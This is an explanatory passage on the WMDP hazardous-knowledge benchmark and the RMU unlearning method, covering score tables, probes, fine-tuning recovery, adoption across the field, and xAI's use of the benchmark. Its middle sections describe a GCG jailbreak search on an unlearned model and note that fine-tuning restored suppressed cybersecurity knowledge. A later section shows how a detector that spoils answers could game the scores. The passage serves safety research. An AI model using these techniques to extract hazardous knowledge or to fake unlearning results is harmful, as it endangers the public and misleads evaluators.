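The forget loss depends only on activations at one layer. A loss that targets a fact directly would be hard to write, because nobody knows which weights carry the fact. Even methods that work on a model's predictions don't target facts directly. SCRUB, an older method that Li and colleagues adapted for comparison, pushes the model's predicted probabilities on the forget corpus away from those of the original model. RMU is even less direct, because it doesn't use predictions at all.

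Two very different models could therefore have the same forget loss. Suppose one has lost all its knowledge of a virus, another still has that knowledge in its weights, and both produce the vector $c \cdot u$ whenever the subject comes up. The forget loss is zero for both, and if both also process ordinary text as before, the training objective doesn't favor the first. The second probably takes smaller changes to the weights, since the model only has to detect the subject and add a vector.

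RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged, so those weights cannot have lost anything. In Zephyr-7B, 29 of the 32 layers are identical before and after unlearning. If later layers contributed to an answer about virology in the original model, they still hold whatever they contributed, but they no longer receive activations they can use.

It is harder to judge whether the three changed layers lost knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* hypothesizes that they may have. RMU leaves the input weights fixed, so the neurons that responded to hazardous text still do, but training has shifted their output weights towards the random vector. If the model needed those neurons' original output to answer a question, this shift would have removed some of its knowledge as a side effect. Preliminary experiments to test this were inconclusive.

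## What did the original experiments show?

RMU removed most of Zephyr-7B's advantage over random guessing on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and it barely changed the model's scores on general tests. It also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary virology questions to about chance. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its score on the cybersecurity questions.

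Li and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral, and published the unlearned Zephyr-7B for others to study. The table shows their May 2024 results for that model. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, repeats the main scores. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Test | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU |
|---|---:|---:|
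| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| MMLU computer security | 65% | 45% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 |

### How close to chance?

Li and colleagues described the WMDP scores after unlearning as near random. For a model that guesses on $n$ four-option questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and 25%, is

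$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

The standard error on the 1,273 biology questions is 1.2 percentage points, so the unlearned model's score of 31.2% is about five standard errors above chance. The model got about 397 questions right. Guessing would average about 318 and would produce a score that high less than once in a million tries. On the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the standard error is just under one point, and the score of 28.2% is about 3.3 standard errors above chance. A model with no useful information about the answers would be very unlikely to get either score.

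The size of the remaining margin is easier to judge with a simple model of test-taking. Suppose that Zephyr-7B either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and let $k$ be the share of answers it knows. Its score is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

| Part | Known before | Known after |
|---|---:|---:|
| WMDP-Bio | 52% | 8% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 25% | 4% |

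By this measure, RMU removed about five-sixths of the answers the model knew in each field. The raw score fell by 32 points in biology but only 16 in cybersecurity, because Zephyr-7B started just 19 points above chance in cybersecurity, which left any unlearning method much less room to show an effect.

The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random is crude. A model with partial knowledge might rule out one wrong option and guess among the other three, which would give it 33% on those questions. Zephyr-7B would score 31.2% if it could do this on about three-quarters of the biology questions and knew none of the answers outright. So "8% known" could mean that the model fully knows a few answers or that it has partial knowledge of most of the subject, and the total score doesn't distinguish between them. Some of the margin above chance may also come from something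 other than knowledge, such as favouring a letter that happens to be correct slightly more often than the others.

All these scores come from one standard prompt format. Li and colleagues fixed the format to make comparisons between methods fairer, since a model's answers can shift with the wording of the prompt. The scores therefore don't show how the unlearned model would perform if someone worded the same questions differently.

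### Other methods, and chemistry

The team compared its method with three others. LLMU trains a model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget and higher probability to random responses. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on that text away from those of the original model. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) finds weights that matter more for the forget corpus than for the retain corpus and shrinks them.

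The next table comes from the first release, which used CUT and the older question set, so its rows can be compared with each other but not with the RMU scores above.

| Model and method | Bio | Cyber | Chem | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.4% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 51.9% | 1.43 |
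| with SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| with CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 40.5% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 54.4% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| with CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 50.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |
| GPT-4, original | 81.6% | 51.8% | 59.7% | 83.4% | 9.13 |

LLMU did badly on every measure, lowering the biology score by only six points and leaving the model unable to hold a conversation. SCRUB lowered the biology score about halfway to chance. Of these three methods, SSD lowered the cybersecurity score the most, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. CUT was the only method that brought either the biology or the cybersecurity score close to 25%, and it lowered the MMLU score the least.

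The same version of the paper gives two sets of figures for SCRUB. The table shows 43.4% on biology and 1.43 on MT-Bench, but a shorter summary table shows 45.2% and 7.09. These probably come from two different settings of the method. SCRUB forgot about the same amount in both cases, but the model that scored 7.09 converses almost as well as the original, while the one that scored 1.43 can barely converse.

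CUT outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, though those methods were not especially strong. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and the team had to adapt both to language. Li and colleagues also pointed to earlier work in which SCRUB did poorly without most of the training examples it was supposed to remove, which is the situation with hazardous knowledge. For LLMU, they cut each training text to 200 characters, or about two sentences. They did search over settings for all three methods, trying 36 combinations each for LLMU and SSD. After the poor results on Zephyr-7B, they didn't try the three methods on Yi-34B. The experiments therefore show that CUT beat what was readily available in early 2024, but a determined effort might have produced stronger alternatives.

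The search also compared settings on the same tests that the paper reports, looking at how far each setting lowered WMDP scores and how well it preserved MMLU scores. This makes the published figures somewhat favourable to every method. But with over a thousand questions in each of the two fields, that bias could hardly account for drops of 15 to 45 points.

Nobody tried to unlearn chemistry, so it is a useful control. CUT lowered the chemistry scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B by about four points each. Both models could evidently still answer four-option questions on a technical subject, so their low biology and cybersecurity scores don't reflect a general failure with the test format. SSD lowered Zephyr-7B's chemistry score by eight points, which fits the broad damage visible in the model's MMLU score after SSD.

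### Damage to nearby subjects

An average MMLU score detects collateral damage poorly. The test has 14,042 questions, of which 166 are on virology and 100 on computer security. Even if Zephyr-7B had got every question in those two subjects wrong after unlearning, its overall score would have fallen by only 1.1 points. The model could therefore have completely lost its ability in either subject while its score dropped only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

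The virology score fell almost to chance, from 52.4% to 25.9%. The unlearned model answered 43 of 166 questions correctly, and guessing would give about 42. By this measure, RMU removed the virology in a general knowledge test more thoroughly than the hazardous biology it targeted, where the score stayed six points above chance. Computer security fell less far, from 65% to 45%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the share of computer security answers it knew fell from about 53% to 27%.

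Li and colleagues reported these losses and said that their method unlearned too much, removing introductory material along with hazardous material. They contrasted this with college-level biology and computer science, where Zephyr-7B largely kept its knowledge. In the first release, CUT lowered the model's college biology score from 65.3% to 64.6% and its college computer science score from 50% to 47%.

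The larger model, Yi-34B, fared worse under CUT. Its score dropped from 67% to 52% in college computer science, from 88.2% to 81.9% in college biology, and from 84% to 46% in computer security. The computer science and security tests have only 100 questions each, so their scores are imprecise, but a 15-point loss in general computer science is hard to dismiss. The evidence that hazardous knowledge can be cleanly separated from ordinary knowledge comes mostly from Zephyr-7B.

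The team measured the length of the activations in RMU models on the forget corpora and on the specialised retain corpora, which contain general biology papers and ordinary computing text. The activations grew longer on hazardous text and stayed about the same length on the rest, even though training never used the specialised retain corpora. RMU had evidently taught the models to tell the two kinds of text apart with no examples of harmless biology beyond those in Wikipedia. But the virology result shows that the models also treated harmless questions about viruses as hazardous.

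### Reading the activations with probes

A model may hold knowledge that does not appear in its answers, so Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned models. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one layer, computes a weighted sum of them for each answer letter, and picks the letter with the highest sum. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The probes did only slightly better than chance.

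The team concluded that unlearning "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". The result does count against one simple possibility, that the model still works out the right answer but only fails to name it. In that case, a probe should be able to detect a signal in the later layers.

The probing result is weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone. Half of the revised biology set is about 640 questions, while a four-letter probe on Zephyr-7B has more than 16,000 adjustable weights. A classifier with so many more weights than examples can fit its training questions perfectly and still learn little that carries over to new ones. Linear probes also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. And the probes read activations, while the dispute is about whether the knowledge remains in the weights. Since RMU disrupts the activations on hazardous text from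 an early layer onwards, a probe placed after that layer would probably find little even if the later weights still held everything they did before. A probe placed before that layer reads a part of the network that unlearning did not change, so a low score there would not show whether unlearning had worked.

### A jailbreak search on two prompts

The team also tried to force answers out of an unlearned Yi-34B with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the systematic jailbreak method from July 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens (20 in this test) to a prompt and repeatedly changes the string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. Li and colleagues took one question from WMDP-Bio and one from WMDP-Cyber, removed the answer options, and reworded the questions until the original Yi-34B refused to answer.

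GCG overcame the original model's refusals in under 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end processor. This difference supports the argument for unlearning over refusal training, because something other than a refusal was stopping the unlearned model.

The experiment used only two prompts, and Li and colleagues called it qualitative. GCG searches for a string that makes a model start answering instead of refusing. An unlearned model fails for a different reason, so other kinds of attack might work better. The criterion for success was also lenient. The printed part of the original model's biology answer contains only generalities, so the test mainly showed that the model had started to comply. Finally, the unlearned model produced gibberish, whereas a model that simply lacked the knowledge would more likely write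 a fluent wrong answer.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested the proxy assumption directly, using the biology questions that the reviewers had judged too sensitive to publish. If the assumption holds, unlearning should lower scores on these questions as well as on the public ones. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning and found that the two scores moved together, which they took as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology.

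This is the paper's only check on that assumption, and outsiders can't repeat it because the questions are, for good reason, private. It also has only 122 questions, so a model that guesses will usually score between 17% and 33%. The test can therefore reveal a large drop in accuracy but not whether any of the knowledge remains.

Another weakness of the design is that the withheld questions were originally candidates for WMDP-Bio, written by the same experts on the same topics and in the same format. If the forget corpus included the papers behind these questions, the models had trained on material that was meant to be withheld from them. Even without such an overlap, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B to guessing on ordinary virology, so it would be surprising if the model could still answer harder questions about pathogens. The result is good evidence that RMU's effect spreads across the subject. It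 is weaker evidence that a low WMDP score would indicate a loss of sensitive knowledge under a more selective method, which might remove only the public material.

### Fine-tuning after unlearning

Li and colleagues last tested an attacker who controls the model's weights. They applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B's base model, because Zephyr-7B's chat training made it hard to fine-tune on plain text. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on cybersecurity text until the loss stopped falling. Its WMDP-Cyber score recovered, and they concluded that the method does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. The published curve was produced with the first release's method and questions. The May version reused it for RMU and noted this.

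This failure is weak evidence about whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. According to the figure's caption, the fine-tuning text was the forget corpus, which consists of detailed passages on offensive hacking. A model that had lost the subject could have relearned it from those passages, so the recovery is consistent with both removal and suppression. The accompanying text in one version of the paper instead names the retain corpus, which covers ordinary computing topics such as databases. Recovery from that corpus would point much more strongly to suppression, because it would teach the model little about attacks. The caption is probably right, since it names the forget corpus in both versions. Later researchers ran more careful versions of this test.

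### Claims and caveats

Li and colleagues made a stronger claim when they announced their method than they did in the conference abstract. They announced CUT as a method that "removes hazardous knowledge", but in the abstract they wrote only that RMU reduces performance on WMDP and that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use". The experiments support the abstract but don't establish that the method removes knowledge. They also acknowledge in the paper that a three-layer method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", which is hard to reconcile with the announcement.

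Li and colleagues listed three ways in which unlearning could reduce risk, and the evidence for them is uneven. It could protect a closed model whose refusals have failed. The multiple-choice scores support this, and the two jailbreak searches add a little more support. Unlearning could also remove hazardous knowledge from a model before release. That may help with users who mean no harm, but the fine-tuning check shows that it would do little to hinder attackers who retrain the model. The team had excluded such attackers from its threat model.

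The remaining use is against customers who fine-tune a model through a company's API, where unlearning would come after the fine-tuning. None of the reported checks used this order. The fine-tuning experiment applied unlearning first, so it doesn't show whether RMU would work on a model that someone had just trained on hazardous text.

The results also support the team's warning against relying on WMDP alone. A developer who looked only at the two WMDP scores and the MMLU average would see near-complete success and miss the lost virology knowledge and the recovery of unlearned knowledge after fine-tuning.

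## How did WMDP and RMU become the default target?

WMDP became the usual test for removing hazardous knowledge largely because researchers could download the whole experiment: the questions, the training texts, RMU's code and an unlearned model. One processor was enough to run it. By October 2024, WMDP was among the most common benchmarks for language-model unlearning of any kind. At least one large developer, xAI, uses it to measure hazardous knowledge in its new models, though xAI has ties to the people who built the benchmark.

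### Reception in March 2024

Li and colleagues announced WMDP as both a measure of hazardous knowledge in any language model and a test of methods for removing it. They also wrote that CUT reduced WMDP scores to random chance, though only Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score had fallen that far.

TIME called the technique a "mind wipe" but described Yi-34B's scores of 31% and 29% more cautiously, as fairly close to chance. It still took the scores to suggest that most of the hazardous knowledge had gone. Wang told the magazine that a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe. He also said that laboratories had shown models could be harmful, but that nobody had a benchmark for discussing how dangerous one model was compared with another. This second remark goes further than the paper, in which a high score is only a reason to look more closely. TIME itself gave a counterexample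 in GPT-4, which scored 82% on the biology questions even though recent research suggested that it gave would-be bioterrorists no more help than the internet did.

Bogen doubted that low scores show the knowledge has been removed. Hendrycks defended the method, saying the team had tried several ways of checking whether the knowledge was gone and of drawing it back out. Both agreed that safety would need several layers of protection.

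Smaller outlets simplified more. DailyAI's *WMDP measures and reduces LLM malicious use with unlearning* (2024) said that a model with a higher score is more dangerous. It also suggested that the provider of a closed model could use CUT to make the model forget dangerous information even if someone later fine-tuned it maliciously. The Center for AI Safety's proposal was weaker, since the provider would run unlearning again after each customer's fine-tuning. DailyAI did report the damage to the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, and the problem with open-weight models.

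Some researchers outside the team responded by working on the method itself. Two of them analyzed the published Zephyr-7B in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, and Dang and colleagues tried to make the method work in later layers. Both projects relied on the team's released work, which helped critics as much as adopters.

Li and colleagues published their paper in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, which gave later researchers a peer-reviewed source to cite for RMU. The paper's first version and the press coverage refer to CUT instead.

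### A complete experiment to download

Unlearning researchers depend heavily on benchmarks because they can't run the ideal test. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe that test as comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the offending text. For large language models, outsiders often can't get the training data, and retraining would cost too much even if they could. Computer scientists have developed unlearning algorithms with mathematical guarantees, but mostly for much simpler models, so researchers have to test large language models by asking them questions.

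Thaker and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University list the parts that an unlearning benchmark may provide: a model, texts for training it to forget some things and retain others, test questions, and a way to score the answers. Many of these parts are expensive to assemble. The table compares what is tested by WMDP and by four other benchmarks they describe.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Test material |
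|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | 300 questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 0 to 5 |
| TOFU | Invented authors | 4,000 questions and answers |
| RWKU | 200 celebrities | 13,131 questions, some of them adversarial |
| TDEC | Passages of training text | 20,000 passages that are easy to extract word for word |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | 3,668 four-option questions |

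WMDP is the only one of the five that concerns weapons. A researcher who wanted to study hazardous knowledge could use it immediately or spend months recruiting experts and lawyers to build something similar.

WMDP is also simple to run. The Harry Potter benchmark requires sending answers to GPT-4, which costs money and makes the results depend on a commercial model that may change. TOFU requires a model that has first learned about its invented authors, although it comes with one. WMDP works on ordinary models as they are, and a program can score it from the logits of the four answer letters.

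EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that runs many benchmarks in a standard way. It supports both WMDP and MMLU, so researchers can get the two main scores without writing any test code. Using the same program also removes some accidental differences between laboratories, such as small changes in prompt wording.

Using Zephyr-7B kept hardware costs down. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. RMU needs two copies, one frozen and one being trained, or about 28 gigabytes before counting the working memory for training. That fits on a single GPU of the kind many university groups have. Two copies of Yi-34B take about 136 gigabytes, while a typical high-end research GPU in 2024 had 80.

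Li and colleagues released their code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse or modify it. Another group could use the code, the corpora and the published Zephyr-7B model to reproduce the main result, and then change one thing at a time.

### Why researchers stayed with Zephyr-7B

The first published results gave researchers a further reason to keep using the same model. They could run a new method on Zephyr-7B and compare its scores with RMU's published ones. On a different model, they would first have to search for good RMU settings. A careless search would make RMU look worse than it is and the new method look better, so reviewers have good reason to prefer the familiar set-up.

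OpenUnlearning, an open-source toolkit from 2025, made the set-up even easier to repeat. It combines unlearning methods, including RMU, and benchmarks, including WMDP, in one code base. Its ready-made WMDP experiment uses Zephyr-7B, and a researcher can run several methods on the same test by changing a configuration file. The toolkit reduces the risk that two groups get different results because their code differs, but it also makes the choices of March 2024 the default for people who had no reason of their own to choose them.

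Zephyr-7B starts with a low cybersecurity score, which leaves any new method little room to show an effect. CUT also looked more selective on Zephyr-7B than on Yi-34B, so a method tested only on Zephyr-7B may cause more damage in other models than its published scores suggest.

Papers that use WMDP and MMLU can differ in how they measure retained knowledge. According to Thaker and colleagues, WMDP's retained questions come from four MMLU subjects: college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security. These subjects are the closest to the hazardous material, so unlearning is most likely to damage them. The overall MMLU average is easier to report, but it hides most of that damage.

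### The survey of 72 papers

The same paper has the best count of how researchers used these benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues surveyed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in Awesome LLM Unlearning, a public GitHub list, to justify their focus on a few popular tests. They recorded which questions each paper used to check forgetting. They call these questions the forget set, and the corresponding questions about retained knowledge the retain set. These sets differ from the forget and retain corpora used in training.

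They found that 82% of the papers, or about 59, had this two-part structure. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%, or about 22 papers. Almost half of the papers used at least one of the five most common benchmarks, which were TOFU, WMDP, TDEC, Who's Harry Potter and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe model responses.

The 31% is a joint figure for two benchmarks, so WMDP's own share was at most 31%, and at least 69% of the surveyed papers did not use it. WMDP can still be called the default, but only for hazardous knowledge. Much of the literature dealt with privacy, copyright or memorised text, for which a test about weapons would make little sense. It would be fairer to calculate WMDP's share among papers that set out to remove dangerous knowledge, but the survey did not count those separately.

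WMDP came out in March 2024, and groups that began using it then would have needed time to produce papers. The survey appeared that October, so its figure probably understates how common WMDP had become by the end of the year. The share for 2025 or 2026 could be higher, or lower if newer benchmarks have replaced it.

Thaker and colleagues acknowledged that the list might reflect its curators' biases or the trends of the moment. A curator who follows benchmark research, for example, would be more likely to add papers that use well-known benchmarks. With only 72 papers, a difference of seven would also change any of these percentages by about ten points. The 82% figure would remain high even if the list were considerably biased, but the 31% figure is less reliable.

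They also counted citations. Papers that used the five most common benchmarks made up less than half of the sample but received over 80% of its citations. Influential papers may have clustered around those benchmarks, but the total may also include citations to the papers that introduced TOFU and WMDP, which both appeared in 2024. Most people who use a benchmark cite the paper that introduced it, so the share could be high even if ordinary papers using TOFU or WMDP were cited no more than the rest.

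The survey's findings about how researchers used the results are more worrying. Li and colleagues had warned against relying on WMDP alone, but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that did. They say that many more combined it with only one or two other datasets, whose creators had issued similar warnings. In their judgment, most papers using the popular benchmarks cited them uncritically as measures of success. The four papers are easy to check, but this last judgment is a matter of interpretation, and their paper was written to argue that the benchmarks are weak.

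They blame this partly on the warnings themselves, which they found too vague for a reader to know what conclusions a good score supports. Other researchers had already proposed more demanding metrics, including trying to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but most papers kept reporting the measures that came with the benchmark. This is understandable, since each additional test takes work and might make a new method look worse, but as a result the original set-up shaped the field more than its creators' advice about how to use it did. Thaker and colleagues went on to show that even harmless changes to the questions could undermine apparent successes.

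### WMDP in xAI's documents

WMDP's other role, measuring how much a model knows, is easiest to follow at xAI, which develops the Grok models and now also does business as SpaceXAI. The company's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, released in February 2025, listed WMDP among five benchmarks it had considered for weapons and other catastrophic harms. The draft included example thresholds for WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, with GPT-4's scores for reference, but none for WMDP-Chem.

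The next table compares those figures with the results for two later models. The latest results come from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which the company released on 12 August and revised five days later.

| Part | Example threshold | GPT-4 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3% | 83.2% | 90.1% |
| WMDP-Chem | none | not listed | 87.3% | 85.3% |

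The example thresholds were so low that GPT-4, then almost two years old, exceeded both. Even the much weaker Zephyr-7B would have scored only just below the biology threshold. A competitive new model was unlikely to stay below 65% if it simply answered the questions. xAI may have intended to test Grok with its safeguards on and count refusals as wrong answers, since the draft said such benchmarks could measure resistance to misuse as well as capability.

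Under the draft, safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds, though xAI allowed that a model's benefits might sometimes outweigh a particular risk. xAI described the thresholds as examples and planned to choose the real ones later. Grok 4.6 scored above the examples by 25 points in biology and 40 points in cybersecurity. This doesn't show that xAI broke a commitment, because the company never adopted those figures in the draft and ran the 2026 tests without its production safeguards.

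The standard that replaced them is unclear. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* described the model's knowledge of dual-use biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", and the Grok 4.6 card placed the newer model below the company's safety thresholds. That card refers readers to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026) for these thresholds. The framework's account of how xAI measures and accepts risk mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no number for WMDP, so readers can't tell what score would have been too high or whether WMDP affects the decision at all.

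WMDP has also become less prominent in the framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) mentioned "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus" as an example of how the company builds outside standards into its benchmarks. The 2026 version keeps nearly the same sentence but omits the example. It says that xAI may use public and internal benchmarks for weapons of mass destruction.

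The newer scores show another difficulty with this use. If xAI ran the full revised question set, Grok 4.6 missed about 127 of the 1,273 biology questions and Grok 4.5 missed about 116. A difference of 11 questions is too small to separate the models. The chemistry difference, about eight questions out of 408, could also be due to chance. Only the cybersecurity score rose clearly, by about 137 questions. Biology scores are already at 90%, so the next model has little room to score higher, and any errors in the answer key would leave even less.

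As models' starting scores rise, WMDP becomes less useful for measuring what new models know but more useful for studying unlearning. A model that begins at 90% can fall 65 points before it reaches chance, which makes partial forgetting easier to distinguish from nearly complete forgetting. Researchers benefit from this only if they move from Zephyr-7B to stronger models.

xAI's decision to use WMDP is weak evidence of independent uptake. Hendrycks advises xAI on safety, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted. He is also one of the researchers behind the Virology Capabilities Test, another benchmark in the draft. His involvement doesn't make WMDP a poor choice, but a company with no such connection might have chosen differently. Nor did the draft immediately lead to published results. Nolan reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without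 a system card, the safety report that other leading developers usually publish with a new model.

### Did WMDP set the agenda?

People worried that language models could help someone build weapons before WMDP existed, as the executive order and the companies' own tests show. Li and colleagues cited earlier proposals to filter dangerous text out of training data. By the time WMDP was released in March 2024, unlearning had already spread from privacy research to language models.

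With WMDP, Li and colleagues gave unlearning researchers a weapons-related target and a method, RMU, that came close to meeting it but left room for improvement. They argued that the lack of a public benchmark was holding back work on removing hazardous knowledge. Others took up WMDP quickly, which fits that argument but would also fit a fast-growing field that needed something new to test on.

Government concern only partly explains why WMDP and RMU became the default target. The executive order called for ways to measure dangerous capabilities, which gave the team a good reason to build a test, but it did not call for removing knowledge from models. Unlearning researchers had more immediate reasons to pick WMDP, such as the free code and the published baseline. Those reasons still applied after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. OpenUnlearning appeared later that year, as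 did *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which continued the work on RMU.

TOFU, a benchmark unrelated to weapons or the executive order, was at least as familiar to unlearning researchers as WMDP by late 2024. Any well-packaged benchmark released in those months might therefore have attracted a following, whatever its subject. If so, growing demand for tests explains much of WMDP's popularity, and its subject mainly determined which researchers would use it.

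Someone else might not have produced an equivalent to WMDP. Anthropic and OpenAI kept most of their test material private and had no obvious reason to give academics a public target. WMDP required money, specialists in several fields, legal advice and a willingness to publish questions close to dangerous material. Without it, research on removing hazardous knowledge would probably have started later or used a narrower test, perhaps one limited to biology.

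Citation counts can't settle these questions. The same paper introduced WMDP and RMU, so a citation may refer to the test, the method, the threat models or just the idea that language models could help terrorists. Critics such as Thaker and colleagues cite it too. Even a perfect count would not show what the citing researchers would have worked on without the paper.

Measures of software use have similar problems. One undated record of Li and colleagues' code repository shows 121 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 32 forks, which are copies made for further development. These numbers are modest for such a familiar benchmark, but researchers can run WMDP through EleutherAI's program or OpenUnlearning without visiting the original repository, so integration into other tools can keep its counts low.

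Direct reuse is better evidence that WMDP and RMU became common starting points for technical work. Dang and colleagues had to run RMU to find where it failed and to develop Adaptive RMU, and the OpenUnlearning developers had to implement both RMU and WMDP. A stronger check would compare the questions, model and baseline used in each hazardous-knowledge paper from before and after March 2024. The survey of 72 papers has only part of that information.

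There is much less evidence that WMDP and RMU set the agenda for developers. Hendrycks had hoped that unlearning would become standard in future models, but xAI adopted the WMDP benchmark without listing unlearning among its safeguards. xAI's 2025 draft named refusal training, filters and circuit breakers, a technique that interrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful output. Of these, circuit breakers were the closest to CUT, the unlearning method released with WMDP, because both came from representation engineering. xAI's June 2026 framework no longer mentions circuit breakers. It lists safety training, system prompts and filters, which leave the model's hazardous knowledge largely in place.

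## What did the benchmark reward?

Most papers that used WMDP tried to lower a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions to about 25% while keeping its MMLU accuracy near its starting level. A method can do this by removing knowledge or by recognising hazardous questions and spoiling the answers, and the two scores look the same either way. RMU's successors have brought WMDP scores so close to 25% that many of the remaining differences in score could be due to chance.

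### What the two scores leave open

Suppose a developer unlearns nothing and puts a detector in front of the original model. Ordinary questions go through to the model, but when the detector flags a question as hazardous, the system picks a letter at random. Let $r$ be the share of WMDP questions that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of MMLU questions that it flags by mistake. If the flagged questions are neither easier nor harder than the rest, the system's scores are

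$$W = (1-r)\,W_0 + 0.25\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad M = (1-f)\,M_0 + 0.25\,f$$

where $W_0$ and $M_0$ are the original model's scores on WMDP and MMLU. Zephyr-7B starts at 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU. A detector that flags 95% of the biology questions and 3% of the MMLU questions would bring those scores to 26.9% and 57.1%. RMU's published scores are 31.2% and 57.1%. The system would beat RMU on biology and equal it on MMLU with all its knowledge still in the weights. To match RMU's biology score, the detector would need to flag only 84% of the questions.

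The goal rewards a method for telling two groups of questions apart and spoiling the answers to one of them. Neither formula measures whether the knowledge has left the weights, what the model writes without multiple-choice options, or how hard it would be to restore the knowledge. Accuracy can also fall in any MMLU subject without penalty, as long as the average holds.

The MMLU half of the goal is still necessary, because WMDP scores follow general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that around half of them largely measured capability. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety progress. Safety scores for weaponization risk, the category that includes WMDP, were significantly negatively correlated with capability, so more capable models looked less safe. The scores in the first WMDP release fit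 this pattern. GPT-4 scored highest on both MMLU and WMDP-Bio, Yi-34B came second and Zephyr-7B came last.

The direction of this correlation partly protects WMDP from safetywashing, since a developer can't present a generally better model as a safer one. But a developer can still lower the WMDP score by making the model worse at everything. In an extreme example from *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one variant of the paper's method had the lowest average WMDP score in the experiment, 24.3%, but scored only 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

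### A prompt and a filter as baselines

In March 2024, the month WMDP came out, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya et al., 2024) tested crude versions of the detector without changing the model's weights. The simplest baseline put a sentence before every question, telling the model to answer incorrectly if the query could be used to create a weapon.

They also built a filter from a second language model, LLaMA-2-7b. The filter first checked whether a question contained topics such as biology or computer science. If it did, the filter then checked whether the question would be appropriate for a general college exam. If it was not appropriate, the system prompted the original model to give a random incorrect answer.

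The table shows their results beside the published figures for SSD and RMU. The last row gives the results for a trained classifier that Thaker and colleagues tested later in 2024, in their paper on weak benchmarks.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% | 65% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 38.0% | 52% |
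| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 45% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 66% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 56.6% | 48.2% | 64% |
| Trained classifier | 31.7% | 39.8% | 54.1% | 49.4% | 66% |

The filter did about as well as SSD on the WMDP questions and kept 16 more points of MMLU accuracy. So two questions put to another model did better overall than a method that edits the weights. RMU was still far ahead of the filter, by 16 points in biology and nine in cybersecurity. The claim in the paper's abstract that guardrails achieve results "comparable to finetuning" is fair for SSD but not for RMU on the two subjects that RMU targets. (The filter beat RMU by ten points in chemistry, but nobody had trained RMU to forget chemistry.)

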